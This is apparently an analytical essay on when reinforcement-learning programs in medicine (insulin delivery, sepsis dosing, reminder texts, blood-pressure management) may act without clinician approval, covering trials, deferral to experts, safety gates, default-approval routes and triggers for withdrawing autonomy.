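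The REINFORCE trial, reported in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024), randomised 60 people with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes to daily texts chosen by RL or to a control group that received no texts. The program varied five features of the messages, such as whether they mentioned loved ones or reported how many days in the past week the person had taken their medication. Electronic pill bottles recorded when people opened them, and the program used this record to choose later texts.

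Over six months, average adherence was 74.3% with the texts and 67.7% without them, a difference of 6.6 percentage points. Adjusting for differences between the groups roughly doubled the estimate to 13.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1), which is a reason for caution in such a small trial. Because the control group received no messages, ordinary reminders might have worked just as well. The program's predictions improved during the trial, which is some evidence that it learned.

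The strongest clinical result comes from Piette, Newman and colleagues (2022), in *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*. They compared standard telephone therapy for chronic pain with therapy whose type and intensity an RL program adjusted for each patient. According to the trial's protocol, published under the same title, the program used daily step counts as feedback. Some patients improve after a few sessions, so giving everyone ten hour-long calls would waste time that therapists could spend on patients who need it. Therapists still provided the therapy, while the program divided their time among patients.

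The trial had 278 patients. Healio (2022) reports that the program worked as well as standard therapy and took less of the therapists' time. At six months, about twice as many patients in the RL group had a clinically meaningful improvement in disability and pain. This comparison is more demanding than REINFORCE's because the control group also received an effective treatment. But it doesn't show that RL was necessary, since a simple rule that shortened calls for patients who were doing well might have worked about as well.

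### Conditions for acting without approval

The two groups suggest seven conditions.

One condition for some autonomy is a reliable and frequent signal. An insulin program gets about 288 glucose readings a day, so it can correct a bad dose soon after giving it. The signal also has to measure what matters. In septic shock, for example, better blood pressure doesn't guarantee better survival.

Some autonomy may be acceptable when the effects of a decision are small or reversible. An unwanted text is a nuisance, while too much insulin is dangerous but usually correctable. Zhao notes that reversibility can be misleading for programs that allocate scarce services. Skipping one person's call is easy to put right, but repeatedly skipping the same kind of person creates an inequality that can't be seen in any single decision.

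**Bounded actions.** A limit on each dose helps most when feedback is frequent. The total error before anyone corrects it is roughly:

total error = largest error per dose × number of doses before correction

Suppose a faulty sensor makes a pump give 0.1 unit of extra insulin every five minutes, and each unit lowers the wearer's glucose by 50 mg/dL. If the fault lasts 30 minutes, she gets 0.6 extra units, which lower her glucose by 30 mg/dL. If it lasts four hours, the length of the AI Clinician's time step, she gets 4.8 extra units, which would lower her glucose by 240 mg/dL and could easily be fatal.

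Some autonomy may be acceptable when the system has a safe fallback. When an insulin program loses its sensor, the pump can return to a preset rate. Similarly, each time Oralytics ran, it prepared a schedule for the next 70 days in case the phone couldn't get a new one. The schedule used the latest data for the first day and partly estimated data for the rest of the first two weeks. After that, the chance of a prompt at each decision was 50%.

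**An agreed goal.** Glucose control has one, and someone who downloads a walking app presumably wants to walk more. Sepsis treatment may lack one.

**Monitoring.** Trella and colleagues sorted possible faults in Oralytics by severity. *Red* faults could harm participants or ruin the trial's data, *yellow* ones stopped the program from learning or personalising, and *green* ones only needed to be recorded for later analysis. Red and yellow faults triggered an immediate email to the engineers. By spring 2024, the RL program had caused no red faults.

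Staff once noticed on a dashboard that only a small fraction of participants had any prompts scheduled. The RL program was working, but other software in the system hadn't waited long enough for its output and had sent some phones a blank schedule. Engineers fixed this the next business day. Trella and colleagues classed the fault as green, although those participants had lost part of their treatment. Missed prompts do little harm, but sending a blank schedule to a vasopressor pump could kill a patient within minutes.

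Consent helps make some autonomy acceptable. Someone who wears an insulin system has chosen it and can turn it off. People in the Oralytics and REINFORCE trials had joined a study, where exploration is also easiest to justify.

These conditions lead to different conclusions for three tasks:

| Condition | Automated insulin delivery | AI Clinician dosing in sepsis | Reminder messages |
|---|---|---|---|
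| Signal | Glucose every five minutes | Frequent vital signs, but survival known only after 90 days | Daily behaviour, with some missing data |
| Effects | Dangerous, but often correctable within minutes | Possibly permanent or fatal | Mostly annoyance |
| Bounds | Limits on each dose | 25 combinations, with no upper limit on the highest levels | Limits on the number of messages |
| Fallback | Preset rate or manual control | Hold the dose and call a doctor | Fixed or random schedule |
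| Goal | Agreed glucose range | Survival, which patients may weigh against disability | A habit the person has chosen to improve |
| Monitoring | Alarms and the wearer | Constant, but staff can't recognise every bad dose | Dashboards and automatic warnings |
| Consent | Usually possible | Often impossible at the time | Usually possible |
| Reasonable autonomy | Acts alone, with the wearer as backup | Advice only, until trials support more | Acts alone, and may keep learning |

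A task doesn't have to meet every condition equally well for some autonomy to be acceptable. Reminder messages have a poorer signal than insulin delivery, but mistakes matter so little that this is tolerable. Narrowing a task can also change whether autonomy is acceptable. Even for a patient with sepsis, a program that only held blood pressure at a doctor's target would have a frequent signal and a clear goal, as Joosten and colleagues' controller did.

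The main weakness of this list is that it comes from systems that people have already built and tested. It can't show that meeting all seven conditions is enough, or that a system that fails one must be unsafe. A hospital with no specialist available at night might reasonably accept a worse score than one with a specialist at every bedside. The conditions are best used to decide which systems deserve a trial of autonomous action, and the trial still has to show that patients do well.

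### Silent testing and deferral

Developers can extend a program's autonomy gradually, starting with silent testing, in which nobody acts on its recommendations. Rokach counted 1,802 registered trials at this stage, 21% of the total. Silent testing can reveal missing data, delayed recommendations and doses outside the permitted range. It can't show whether the recommendations help, because patients still receive the treatment their doctors choose. For example, if a program recommended a much lower dose of vasopressor at noon, its data at four o'clock would come from a patient who had received the doctor's higher dose.

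The next step is to let the program act only when it is likely to be right. Zhao criticizes many studies for measuring uncertainty without specifying how the program should respond to it. The program could defer to a person, collect more information or choose from a smaller set of actions. A program that abstains at the right times may do more good even though it handles fewer cases.

Suppose a program makes 100 decisions, of which 80 seem clear and 20 uncertain. It is wrong in 2 of the clear cases and 6 of the uncertain ones. If a doctor would be wrong in only 3 of the uncertain cases, leaving those 20 to the doctor would lower the total number of errors from 8 to 5, but the 2 errors in the clear cases would remain.

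### A safety gate in a simulator

Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, combined deferral with fixed safety rules. Their program has five networks, each of which estimates the value of every treatment. It chooses the treatment with the highest average estimate and measures how much the networks disagree:

CV = standard deviation of the five estimates ÷ size of their average

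The program takes the largest *coefficient of variation* (CV) among the available treatments and compresses it to a number between 0 and 1. If the result is above 0.2, the program queries an expert.

If the networks estimate a treatment's value at 48, 50, 50, 50 and 52, the CV is about 0.03 and the program doesn't request help. If the estimates are 30, 45, 50, 55 and 70, the average is still 50, but the CV is 0.29, which compresses to 0.28, and the program requests help. If all five estimates in the second example were 45 points lower, their spread would be the same, but the average would be 5 and the CV about 2.9. The program would therefore tend to request help when the expected result was close to zero, whether or not it was unusually uncertain.

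Agreement among the five networks can also be falsely reassuring, because they all learn from the same records and confounding can bias them in the same way.

A safety gate, which works like a shield, also checks the chosen treatment. It compares vital signs with permitted ranges and screens for drugs the patient shouldn't receive. If oxygen is critically low, it requires a conservative treatment and consultation with an expert.

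Qin and colleagues tested the system on artificial patients with ten measurements and five possible treatments. After 1,000 steps, they made new patients about 22 years older to see whether the system would adapt. It queried the simulated expert at 13% of steps, compared with 14% to 21% for four other learning methods.

All five methods had a safety rate of 100%, meaning that every recommended action passed the gate. In an earlier test without continued learning, all five scored 99.9%, although one method's average return was less than half that of the others. Because good and bad policies score the same, the safety rate is little use for deciding which one to trust. Such high rates are also hard to reconcile with the simulator's settings, which would start about a third of patients with glucose outside the gate's permitted range.

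Asking an expert may also fail to protect the patient whose case prompted the question. The program stores uncertain cases until it has enough for a batch, then selects a varied set for the expert to label. This is an efficient way to learn, but deferral helps a patient in intensive care only if the program waits for an answer before it acts, or does something safe in the meantime. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the study depends on the accuracy of its simulator and that the system still needs testing with real users.

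### Three routes for a decision

In *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (May 2026), Singh, Gupta and colleagues at the company Altitude propose a more detailed arrangement for chronic diseases such as high blood pressure and diabetes. They argue that chronic disease suits RL better than sepsis does because patients face dozens to hundreds of decisions a year and regular measurements show whether treatment is working. They estimate that a reward based on death would give a program about 0.01 informative events per patient each year, while a reward based on changes in blood pressure measured at home could give it 5 to 30.

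They separate *clinical* actions, such as changing a drug, from *operational* ones, such as booking a visit. Each proposed action then takes one of three routes:

| Route | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous execution | The program acts | Booking a follow-up visit, sending a refill reminder |
| Clinician review with default | A clinician sees the recommendation, but the program proceeds if she doesn't answer in time | A standard increase in medication that guidelines support |
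| Clinician decision required | Nothing happens until a clinician decides | Starting a new kind of drug, treating a patient with an unusual history |

Imagine a 58-year-old man whose blood pressure was 154/94 when he started a low dose of a common drug. Nine weeks later it averages 148/90 at home, and the program proposes doubling the dose. The proposal would pass through these steps:

1. **Progress.** The target is below 130/80. Singh and colleagues count a fall of 15 points in the upper number as the first meaningful improvement and suggest allowing eight weeks for it. He has managed only 6 points in nine weeks, so the program marks him as *stalled* and gives his case higher priority.
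2. **Type of action.** Doubling the dose is a clinical action, so the program can't do it alone. It can book a blood test to check his kidneys, provided that he has agreed to be contacted and hasn't already had too many messages.
3. **Feasibility.** The program estimates whether the change would actually happen. If the clinic has a 90% chance of being able to carry it out and the clinician a 60% chance of being willing, the combined probability is 54%, and the option remains open.
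4. **Risk.** The increase is standard, he has no acute illness, and it doesn't conflict with his stated wishes.
5. **Uncertainty and typicality.** The program is moderately confident, and its training data include many patients like him. It sends the proposal to a clinician with a default.
6. **Response.** She can approve or reject it. If she does neither before the deadline, the dose doubles.

If the blood test showed that his kidneys were getting worse, or if he had asked not to take more medication, the proposal would go to a clinician without a default. Singh and colleagues check typicality separately from confidence because a program can report high confidence for a kind of patient it wasn't trained on. The typicality check addresses a gap in Qin and colleagues' method, but only if the unusual feature appears in the patient's data.

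The feasibility step could further reduce care for patients who already receive less of it. For example, if a clinic rarely manages to arrange specialist referrals for patients without transport, the program may learn to stop suggesting them. Singh and colleagues recognise this problem and leave each organisation to decide how to handle it.

The researchers base their reward on the blood pressure and glucose targets in an American government payment scheme, and argue that this makes it more valid than one researchers invent. Using these targets makes the goal public and consistent, but they may not match what an individual patient wants.

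So far, Singh and colleagues have tested their learning methods only on simulated patients. How often real clinicians would answer before the deadline is unknown.

### When the clinician does not answer

The default is the riskiest part of the proposal. A clinician who doesn't answer may agree, but she may also be on leave, have 60 other messages or never have seen this one. Suppose a clinic gets 200 recommendations a month, 3% of them are wrong, and clinicians leave 15% unanswered. Thirty changes would go ahead without review, and on average about one of them would be wrong. During a flu outbreak, clinicians might be too busy to answer half of the recommendations, and an average of three wrong changes a month would go ahead.

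Singh and colleagues want the program to gradually carry out more decisions autonomously as it proves reliable. Counting unanswered recommendations as accepted could also distort the record used to judge that reliability, because a clinic that ignores the program would appear to trust it.

A good argument for the default is that doing nothing also causes harm. Doctors often leave blood pressure treatment unchanged for months when it isn't working, a problem called *therapeutic inertia*, and the default would get those patients treated. But a few more days of moderately high blood pressure rarely do much damage, so the program could use that time to ask a second clinician. Asking would reduce inertia almost as much as the default, and a clinician would check the kidney test before the treatment changed.

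Letting a system act without a person's answer makes more sense when delay is dangerous and the action is the safer choice. For example, some insulin pumps stop delivery when they predict low glucose, whether or not the wearer responds to the alarm. Waiting for a response could be fatal if the wearer is asleep, and a short pause in insulin seldom does serious harm. Doubling a drug dose without an answer makes less sense because the delay is not dangerous and the higher dose is not the safer choice.

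### Withdrawing autonomy

Singh and colleagues explain how a program could gain autonomy in more detail than how it could lose it. Autonomous action should end at once if a sensor fails, a patient withdraws consent, a dose is outside the permitted range, or the supervisor can no longer be reached. Other events, such as a software update, a change in hospital practice, a new group of patients, or worse results in one group than in others, should send decisions back to review until someone has investigated. Zhao recommends that developers specify in advance what these triggers are and who must approve the program's return to autonomy.

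A hospital can also set a numerical trigger. If clinicians normally reject 2% of recommendations, the hospital should expect about 4 rejections in every 200. Ten or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so 10 rejections would be a good reason to stop and look for a cause.

This works only while clinicians review every recommendation. Once a program acts alone, a hospital may check just a sample, as Utah's agreement with Doctronic allows. Suppose an update raises the program's error rate from 2% to 10%. Full review of 200 decisions would uncover about 20 errors if the reviewers caught them all. A 5% sample would include 10 decisions and uncover about one error, which wouldn't stand out. A hospital that reduces review therefore needs another way to detect harm, such as automatic checks of each patient's blood pressure and kidney function after every dose change. It should also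 return to full review for a while after each update, when the program's past record is least informative.
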